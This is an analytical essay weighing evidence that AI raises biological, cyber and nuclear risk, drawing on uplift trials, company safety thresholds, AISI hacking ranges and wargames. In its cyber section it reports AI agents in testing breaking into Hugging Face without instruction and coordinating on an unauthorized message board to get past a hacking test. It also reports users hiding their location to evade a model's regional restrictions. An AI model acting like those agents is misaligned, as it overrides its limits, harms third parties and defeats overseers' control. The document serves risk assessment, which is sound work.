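Someone who wants to cause an outbreak has to choose a pathogen, design any changes to it, obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the result. Failure at any stage stops the attack. If an attacker had a 30 percent chance of getting through each stage (an invented figure), the chance of getting through all five would be 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.24 percent. If AI doubled the chance at one stage, the overall chance would double to about 0.5 percent. If AI doubled it at every stage, the overall chance would rise 32-fold, to almost 8 percent. The number of stages at which AI helps therefore matters more than how capable it is at any one of them.

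AI clearly helps with choosing a pathogen, which mostly involves reading, and with some kinds of design. Its measured effect on beginners' laboratory work is small and uncertain. There is little public evidence on whether it helps people obtain materials, though one concern is that it could help disguise orders for dangerous DNA. There is even less evidence on whether it helps with release, which nobody could test ethically.

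A demonstration from 2023 is often cited as evidence that AI can help with the early stages of a biological attack. Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former United Nations weapons inspector, took a sealed container of test tubes to a briefing for officials next to the White House. According to a commentary from RAND, the tubes held ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if someone assembled them properly, and Casagrande said a chatbot had provided the recipe and advice on carrying out an attack. This is reasonable evidence that chatbots could already help with planning. It is much weaker evidence that they could help with laboratory work, because Casagrande was an expert who could tell good advice from bad, and the ingredients were still unassembled.

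### Chatbots and biological models

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which learns mostly from text. It can explain a published method or suggest why an experiment failed. A biological model learns from data such as DNA and protein sequences, and it produces new sequences or predictions, such as the shape of a protein. Beginners probably get more from a chatbot, because a biological model is of little use to anyone who cannot make and test what it designs.

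Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, argues that chatbots are not the key tools for biological design. Kaelber works on AI in bioengineering and on how viruses jump between species. His example is designing proteins that attach to a chosen target. In 2022, a good result was for one design in a thousand to work. By 2025, about half worked, so a team might need to test only two designs to get one success. Kaelber thinks the success rate has changed more than the quality of the best designs, and that the higher rate puts the work within reach of small teams.

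Kaelber also describes a biotechnology company that wants to treat illnesses such as Huntington's disease. The company used AI to redesign the coat of a harmless virus so that it would carry DNA into the brain. The redesigned virus, which cannot copy itself, reached 94 percent of the neurons in the brains of the company's mice. But Kaelber points out that this work resembles changing which organ or species another virus attacks, and he thinks states, companies and even some university laboratories could afford it.

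Bettelheim and Owens report a similar warning from researchers at Johns Hopkins, Oxford and other universities, who said developers often release biological models without basic safety assessments. If Kaelber is right about which tools matter, a limit on frontier chatbots would miss much of the danger at the design stage. That would be a problem for P4 but not for P2.

### Toxic molecules and AI-designed viruses

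*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment in using AI to design chemical weapons. Some of the researchers worked for a small American drug company whose software proposed new molecules and normally penalized those likely to be toxic. For a conference on weapons control, they made the software reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that scored above their threshold. These included the nerve agent VX and many new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than known chemical weapons.

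The researchers did not make any of the molecules, so nobody knows how many would be stable, how many a chemist could produce or how many would be as toxic as the software predicted. Attackers probably did not lack candidate molecules anyway. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, used sarin, which chemists had discovered in the 1930s. The experiment illustrates dual use well, because it showed that a tool built to avoid harm could be turned to the opposite purpose with little effort, but it does not measure uplift.

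Researchers have since made and tested viruses that AI designed. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, *Science*, August 2026) describes work by a team at Stanford University and the Arc Institute. The team used Evo 1 and Evo 2, biological models trained on trillions of letters of genetic code. According to Engadget's *AI is now making new viruses*, the team trained the models further on about 15,000 relatives of ΦX174, a tiny virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. The models then generated about 700,000 possible viruses, and the researchers made the 285 most promising. Sixteen of them worked, or about one in 18, and some reproduced faster than ΦX174.

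All 16 new viruses are bacteriophages, which infect bacteria, not people. The team deliberately excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals, plants or fungi. The work also has an obvious medical use, since a mixture of the new viruses quickly overcame bacteria that had become resistant to a natural phage.

Even so, the experiment was a real advance in design. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, in a commentary summarized in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI and the New Age of Bioweapon*, explain that a complete genome is harder to design than a single protein because the designer must get its overall architecture right, including overlapping genes. They conclude that people can now compose viral genomes with AI but lack the governance to steer that ability safely. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, sees the experiment as a reason to build layers of defense before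 the ability to make biological weapons with AI becomes undeniable.

This experiment differs from designing a human pathogen in several ways. The researchers started from a natural virus that biologists have studied for decades, and its genome has only about 5,400 letters, compared with about 30,000 for a coronavirus. They could also test 285 candidates cheaply by putting them into bacteria. Someone designing a human virus would have no comparable way to find the candidates that worked, and the success rate might be far lower than the one in 18 achieved here. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* found no published study that had used AI to design a new human pathogen from start to finish and confirmed it in experiments, though it argues that the barriers between design and physical production are falling.

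### Tests against expert virologists

Götting and colleagues (2025) created the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test about practical problems in virology laboratories. They meant the questions to be hard to answer by searching the web. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22 percent on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored about 44 percent.

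Novices also do much better on such tests with a model's help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. On three of the four tests with expert scores, the assisted novices beat the experts. Yet they did worse than the models did alone, which suggests that people lose some of the benefit by asking poor questions or rejecting correct answers.

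Test questions usually describe the problem clearly, but a beginner whose experiment has failed may not know what went wrong or what to tell the model. Test scores are therefore a poor guide to how much a model would help someone in a laboratory. Measuring that help requires an experiment in which people do the laboratory work.

### The randomized trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of experience with the relevant laboratory techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous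 requests, were off.

Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Their five tasks used a harmless virus to imitate the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. The researchers' main measure, which they chose before the trial began, was how many participants completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

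Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

Some of the other results favored the AI group. In that group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but met it when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly all the sessions (79.7 percent against 62.5 percent). The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

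The models were least useful in assembling DNA. They often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong supplies, so although people with AI first requested materials sooner, they were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more heavily did not do significantly better at growing cells. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, and people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

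### What a null result can and cannot show

Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in their main result, the success rate with AI compared with the rate without it. AI may have had no effect, or the trial may have been too small to detect one. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI having cut the success rate to about a quarter or having more than doubled it.

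The interval is so wide because only nine people succeeded. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it, and the researchers had made the trial large enough to detect a difference of about that size. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. The researchers later calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

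Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical analysis that allowed for differences among tasks and people. They estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, and they put the probability of any benefit at about 86 percent. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Using the same analysis, they estimated a gain of only 1.3 times for the whole core sequence, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. That is smaller than the 2.7 times that would result if gains of 1.4 times multiplied across three tasks.

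These estimates are good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give beginners very large uplift. If AI had made beginners ten times as likely to succeed at such tasks, the trial would almost certainly have shown it. But modest uplift can still matter. In the earlier attack-rate model, which uses invented inputs, having 1.4 times as many capable attackers would raise the chance of at least one attack in ten years from 39 percent to about 50 percent. Having 0.74 times as many would lower it to 31 percent, and having 2.62 times as many would raise it to 73 percent. We cannot determine from the trial which of these is closest.

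The setting also differed from a terrorist's. Participants had a working laboratory, an inventory that included the right supplies, and tasks that the researchers had separated and partly simplified. A real attacker would have to set up a laboratory, find the supplies and connect the steps, and AI might help with that more or less than it helped in the trial. Even so, while the barrier for beginners was high, five people with almost no experience completed the core tasks in the equipped laboratory using the internet without AI.

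Models have improved since then. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, particularly once people connect them to specialized biological tools. No public trial appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models, so the most important number for P2 is more than a year out of date.

### People who already have training

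The trial also leaves out trained biologists, who may gain more from AI than beginners do. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot a wrong answer and know what to ask next. In a trial that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates wrote plans for difficult virology tasks. Those with AI averaged 64 percent of the marks, compared with 37 percent for those with only the internet, though graders considered none of the plans fully workable. *How to solve AI biosecurity* cites an earlier Anthropic finding that Claude Opus 4 made people 2.53 times as good at relevant tasks in 2025. A RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) found no significant improvement in plans for biological attacks, but its participants used weaker models that often refused to help.

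All these studies graded written work, and there seems to be no public trial of AI's effect on trained biologists in the laboratory. This gap is serious because becoming 1.4 times as likely to succeed could make a biologist who starts with a fair chance dangerous, even though a novice with the same improvement may still almost certainly fail. However, there are far fewer trained biologists than novices, and most of them don't want to hurt anyone.

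### Anthropic's two thresholds

AI companies assess this risk before releasing a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model, defines the two thresholds the company uses. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could take a new weapon from design to release using the model in place of one of the few world-leading experts whose scarcity now prevents most groups from developing such weapons.

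Anthropic treats Opus 5 and a later model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. This seems to conflict with the modest effect that Hong and colleagues measured, but Anthropic is making a cautious assumption. It admits that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model has passed CB-1. It then adds protections, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and security measures against theft of the model's weights. With these in place, Anthropic considers the risk of catastrophe low but not negligible.

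In June 2026, Anthropic assessed Mythos 5, a more capable model. In the system card *Claude Fable 5*, the company concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

So a model can add considerably to the danger and still fall short of CB-2, partly because of how the threshold is worded. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's policy once described CB-2 as help for moderately resourced teams backed by experts, but now requires that a model be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording appears to set a higher threshold, well above what P2 requires.

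*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written by outsiders, examines Anthropic's public evidence on that later model and agrees that the model probably does not reach CB-2. But the reviewers object that this conclusion depends heavily on the judgment of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. They also think that one automated test gave human participants two to ten times the resources it gave the model, which might make the model look weaker than it is. They criticize Anthropic for not disclosing any independent assessment of chemical and biological risks, although it gave outsiders an early version of the model to check for other dangers.

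An AI company may want to understate its model's risks to avoid delaying a product, or to overstate them because warnings about a model's power can serve as advertising. More independent testing would help with both problems.

### What users have tried

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers user activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of possible biological misuse. The users had hidden their countries to get around regional restrictions. Two cases involved research that makes dangerous viruses more harmful or contagious in order to study them. In one example described in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus.

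Such research can lead to vaccines, and Anthropic was not sure what the scientists intended. Anthropic describes the cases as "evidence not of the imminence of biological threats" but of substantial dual-use research linked to states the company regards as a concern. The cases show that trained scientists find the models useful enough to evade the company's controls, but not that anyone came closer to a weapon or that the scientists needed AI.

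### The dispute over hands-on skill

People who are alarmed by these developments point out that models went from answering textbook questions to beating virologists on practical ones within a few years, and that AI has now designed working viruses. Skeptics emphasize how much more it takes to make a weapon than to get a good answer from a model. Belshaw's *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* approvingly quotes one skeptic, Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses on a computer and develops AI for designing proteins. According to Kaelber, skeptics such as Wilke think that designing viruses is too hard for AI to add anything to what the best human experts can do, and that producing a virus would take more expertise than attackers could assemble.

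The claim about the best experts, even if true, does not refute P2, because AI could increase the danger without surpassing the best virologist in the world. It would only have to give some of that virologist's ability to a person who lacks it. The skeptics' claim about production is more important, because it concerns the stages where AI has helped least.

Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by watching and practicing and find it hard to put into words. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. YouTube was popular in Hong and colleagues' trial, which fits this objection, since a video can show a technique that a chatbot can only describe. But the trial also produced evidence against the objection, because more than half of the beginners without AI managed to grow cells. Experts had expected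 this to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Assembling DNA and producing the virus proved harder than expected. Tacit skill is a barrier at some steps, but experts were not good at predicting which ones.

Materials are another barrier. Kaelber says that AI will not enable anyone to make a virus without access to vital parts of the biological supply chain. This barrier is strong for a lone amateur but much weaker for a government laboratory or an employee who already has access. Automated laboratories might weaken it if they let customers order experiments remotely, though the laboratories would still need someone to supply the materials.

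An attacker who changes a virus also has to find out whether the change worked. Kaelber thinks manufacturing and animal testing were probably the most expensive parts of the brain-delivery project, and AI did not make them unnecessary. A virus that does well in cells or mice may not spread among people, and an attacker could hardly test that in secret. The best reply from people worried about AI is that an attacker could use a known pathogen, whose effects on people are already documented. This avoids much of the testing, but defenders may already have diagnostic tests, treatments or vaccines for that pathogen.

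*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a March 2025 report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, reached a conclusion close to the skeptics'. The committee found that AI tools could design simple biological structures such as toxins but not a new self-replicating virus, partly because the necessary data did not exist, and that AI designs still had to be produced and tested. The finding about production has held up better than the one about viruses, which King and colleagues' bacteriophages have since weakened, though the team relied on a natural template and thousands of related genomes.

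Kaelber thinks AI tools already surpass experts at some design tasks, and that moderately skilled people could use them to change existing viruses in dangerous ways. But he does not think AI can invent an entirely new virus, and he expects the near-term danger to resemble that of natural pandemics and older biological weapons programs. His view fits the evidence better than either the idea that a chatbot can turn anyone into a bioterrorist or the idea that AI adds nothing. However, his claim about moderately skilled people relies on his expert judgment, since nobody has published a trial that tests it.

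### P2 at different scales of harm

The evidence for P2 is strongest for attacks that might kill hundreds or thousands of people with a known toxin, chemical or pathogen. Such an attack needs no new design, and AI can help plan it. The randomized trial's best estimate is that AI also helps a little with laboratory work. How much AI increases an attacker's ability remains uncertain. It may have given a complete beginner in 2025 almost no help, but a trained person with a current model could plausibly gain much more.

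The evidence is more indirect for a pandemic that kills millions. The attacker would need a pathogen that spreads well among people with little immunity to it, and the skill to produce it. A state program or a trained group is a more likely source than an amateur, so the most relevant evidence is Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This is one company's assessment, and outsiders have seen only part of the evidence behind it. But P2 could matter here even if AI's effect is small. If AI raised the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills 10 million people from 0.1 percent to 0.14 percent, it would add an average of 4,000 deaths a year.

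There is almost no biological evidence for P2 as it applies to human extinction. AI is known to have designed 16 viruses, all of which infect bacteria. No published experiment has tested whether AI could help anyone meet the conditions that Vermeer's team set out for extinction by disease.

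## AI, cyberattacks and nuclear weapons

AI can supply the skill and labor for a cyberattack to anyone with a computer. Nuclear weapons are different because they require plutonium or other materials that a model's advice can't supply, and nine states already have them. AI matters there mainly because it could affect those states' judgment, the time they have to decide, and their confidence that their weapons would survive an attack. Supporting P2 therefore requires different evidence in each case. Researchers can test a model on a practice network and count how often it takes control, but they can't run that kind of test on a nuclear crisis.

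### Tests on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. Some of its tests are puzzles about a single weakness. Others use a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it.

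In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. That range includes industrial control systems, and no model had solved it before.

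With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of 7 to 65 percent, and six with a rate of 26 to 88 percent. The simulated networks were also easier to attack than many real targets. The models started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and they were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against good defenses.

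AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would take. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. The first rate would multiply the length by about 2.8 in a year, and the second by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend.

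These estimates are least reliable for the best models. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them, so AISI cannot tell how long a task would have to be before they started to fail. AISI also limits how much computation a model can use on each task, which makes the models look weaker than they are.

AISI has since built harder ranges. In December 2026, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's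 *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The result is impressive, but the test favored the models in several ways. AISI had disabled their safeguards. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI was responding to intrusions. A setup error also put the models further inside the network than AISI intended. Peter Haigh, a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity agency, warned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organization or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

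### OpenAI's Critical finding

OpenAI had reached its own conclusion about GPT-6 Astra three months earlier. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, the company announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge dangerous abilities. A model can reach that level in either of two ways:

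- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI based the decision on automated tests and expert assessments. In the expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and planned to restrict the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first.

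Outside evidence supports a large improvement but also shows limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware. Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, compared with 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 17 percent. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

All these tests measure what a model can do by itself. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so these tests include no equivalent of the randomized trial in biology. The best evidence about human attackers comes from incidents. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* describes the NCSC's finding that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September 2026. The attackers exploited old weaknesses, and their tools did nothing an ordinary attacker could not do. But the attacks had become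 faster, more persistent and cheaper.

This suggests that AI has so far contributed more labor than new skill, but labor still matters for P2. If AI lets a criminal group closely examine a thousand companies for what it would otherwise spend on ten, the group will find more victims even if its methods are no better. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* notes that organizations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase could be because victims have become more alert to AI.

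### An attack with no human attacker

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No one had told them to. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the research institute METR found that about 700 agents took part over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files on a message board OpenAI had not authorized, where they tried to work out how to get past a hacking test. OpenAI released its own report on August 26, together with METR's.

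The model of the attack rate given earlier starts with the number of people who intend to cause harm. That number was zero here, so the model would have predicted no attack. The agents were trying to do well on a test and did not need a destructive goal either. The damage was limited. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets.

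OpenAI later recreated similar conditions with its production safeguards off. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, so Astra could still exceed its instructions in some other setting.

### From a breach to a disaster

Most cyberattacks are far less severe than the disasters in P1. According to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026 and considered 80 of them nationally significant, though neither figure measures deaths.

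A cyberattack on the British government's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026 shows that a serious breach can stop short of disaster. The department, which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people, had to take several services offline. But it kept making regular payments, restored its systems in phases and offered telephone support in urgent cases. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, although investigators had not finished their work. If the payments had stopped for two months, many people could have been left unable to buy food.

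A cyberattack is likely to do much more harm if it reaches physical systems such as power stations, water treatment plants or hospital equipment, though much depends on how fast people can restore them. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand. Even a blackout that short is dangerous for some patients. A blackout lasting weeks could also disable water pumps, fuel deliveries and food storage, and the harm done each day would grow as reserves ran out.

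Recovery often depends on backups that the attacker cannot reach. In 2017, the destructive malware NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. The shipping company Maersk lost almost all the servers that controlled access to its network. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) that the only surviving copy of the data Maersk needed to rebuild its network was in its Ghana office, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack.

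Another reason NotPetya spread so widely is that many companies used the same software. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 1 percent chance of a computer failure on a given day. If the failures are independent, an average of one hospital fails per day, and others can take its patients. If all 100 depend on one program that has a 1 percent chance of failing, the average is still one hospital per day, but on one day in a hundred they all fail together. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) describes a milder example, in which hackers attacked software used by supermarkets across Europe and some British meat suppliers found their fridges had warmed up overnight.

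A cyberattack that killed thousands of people would therefore probably have to disable physical systems in many places and keep them down for a long time. AI's success on Cooling Tower is some evidence that it could help disable such systems, though the range is only a simulation. There is much less evidence on whether AI can make the damage last. The NCSC thinks it highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028, but such an attack might not kill anyone. P2 is well supported if the harm in question is more frequent and cheaper breaches, and plausible but untested if it is a regional disaster. To cause human extinction, a cyberattack would have to work through some other technology, such as nuclear weapons or a pathogen.

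### Whether defenders can find the flaws first

P3 faces a stronger challenge in cybersecurity than in biology, because the same model that attacks a system can also test it and help repair it. During one of OpenAI's tests, Astra found two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute used frontier models to look for faults in its own research platform. The UK government is also trying such models in its own defenses, although *When AI leaves the lab* cautions that models that score well in tests may not do as well on real systems.

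Defenders also gain time if companies give them the best models first. AISI found that an open-weight model performed about as well at hacking as frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. Until then, software makers can use Astra to find flaws that many attackers cannot find with a model they control.

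The benefit of finding software flaws before attackers do depends on how many organizations install the repairs. Suppose a new model finds 50 flaws in a widely used program, and the maker repairs them all before attackers get an equally good model. Customers who install the new version are safe from those flaws. But if a fifth of customers do not install it, their copies still have all 50, and attackers can study the repairs to learn what the flaws were.

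Haigh advises organizations to repair flaws within hours instead of days, and to disconnect equipment that they cannot repair or monitor. Many organizations can do this for their office computers. It is harder in the energy industry, where the NCSC found many old systems that were not designed to connect to the internet. An operator may not be able to shut down a power station every time someone finds a flaw in its software. Optimism about defense is therefore most justified for modern, well-maintained software and least justified for some of the equipment whose failure could kill people. If that pattern lasts, P3 could be false for most cybercrime but true for attacks on infrastructure.

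### Four routes to nuclear war

P1 needs little argument for nuclear weapons. P2 depends on whether AI could make an existing nuclear state more likely to use them. It could do so through its use in warning and command systems, the search for hidden weapons, cyberattacks on command systems, and false information during a crisis.

AI could help warning systems tell a missile launch from a harmless event. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported five American missiles after sunlight reflected off clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report wrong, partly because he did not expect the United States to start a war with only five missiles. A better system might not have raised the alarm.

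Even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are extremely rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, and the system detects every attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. About 99 percent of its alarms are then false. If AI makes false alarms 100 times rarer, about half of the remaining alarms are still false, and officers who have seen the system work well for years may trust it too much to question one. Engineers also have no recordings of real nuclear attacks, so they would have to train the AI on simulations and tests. Keeping a human in charge of the launch decision therefore does not remove the danger, because that person may depend on the system to know what is happening.

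A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, so faster analysis with AI could give a president more time to think. But if each side believes the other can decide faster with AI, both may prepare to launch sooner.

AI might also help a country find its enemy's hidden weapons. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that the other could strike back after an attack, so states hide missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that more accurate weapons and better sensors were already making arsenals easier to destroy. AI could make them more vulnerable still by combining large amounts of sonar, radar and satellite data.

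Suppose a country has four missile submarines at sea and its enemy has a 50 percent chance of locating each one, independently of the others. The enemy has only a 6 percent chance of locating all four at once. If its chance of locating each submarine rises to 90 percent, its chance of locating all four rises to 66 percent. A first strike might then look tempting, and the country with the submarines might launch early for fear of losing them. Bostrom calls this danger a "safe first strike."

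There are good reasons to doubt that AI will make submarines that easy to find. The ocean is vast, sensors cannot detect a signal too weak to reach them, and navies can use AI to plan quieter routes or design decoys. An attacker would also need to be nearly certain of finding every submarine, since one survivor could destroy many cities. But a government that wrongly believes its submarines are exposed may behave just as dangerously as one that is right. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND concluded in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) that AI's effect on nuclear strategy may depend at least as much on what rivals think it can do as on what it can actually do.

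Cyberattacks on command systems could create the same fear. A government that finds an intruder in its nuclear communications may not know whether the intruder wants to spy or to prevent it from retaliating. James Acton, in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), pointed out that states use some satellites and communications for both nuclear and conventional forces, so an attack meant to win a conventional battle could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase the speed and scale of hostile operations without fundamentally changing their goals. Even if the goal is only to spy, more intrusions mean more chances for misunderstanding. No public test has tried AI against a real nuclear command system, and AISI's simulated company networks are a poor substitute for one.

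False information can cause trouble even without AI. In December 2016, Pakistan's defense minister read a fabricated news story in which Israel threatened his country with nuclear weapons, and he replied publicly that Pakistan was a nuclear state too, though no crisis followed. AI can now quickly produce many versions of a false article or a false recording of a leader. In 2022, a crude fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his troops to surrender, but he soon denied it. Governments would normally check such a recording against their own intelligence before acting on it. The danger is greatest when they have little time to check, or when an angry public believes the recording and demands a response.

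### Language models in wargames

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested how five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, behave when they play the leaders of nuclear states. In each game, one model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing their actions from a list that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and they often built up their weapons. Nuclear attacks were rare, and were most common with a version of GPT-4 that lacked the usual training in how to behave with users. These models are long out of date, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

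Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, which is intended for military targets in a limited area. All-out nuclear attacks on the enemy's homeland were rare. No model chose to surrender or make a concession, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to give way.

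Perhaps most usefully, Payne found that a model's behavior depended on the setting. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. A government that tested such an adviser in calm conditions could therefore misjudge how it would behave in an emergency.

The 95 percent figure is not an estimate of how often real crises would become nuclear. Leaders have fought wars and faced many crises since 1945 without using a nuclear weapon. They fear for their families and their countries, answer to other people and know what happened at Hiroshima. A language model has been trained on text about these things but has nothing to lose. The models may also have responded as they would to a game, since they were given rules, a list of moves and an opponent to beat. Payne's games also included random accidents that made some actions more violent than the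 model had chosen. With only 21 games among three models, a few habits of one model can affect many results.

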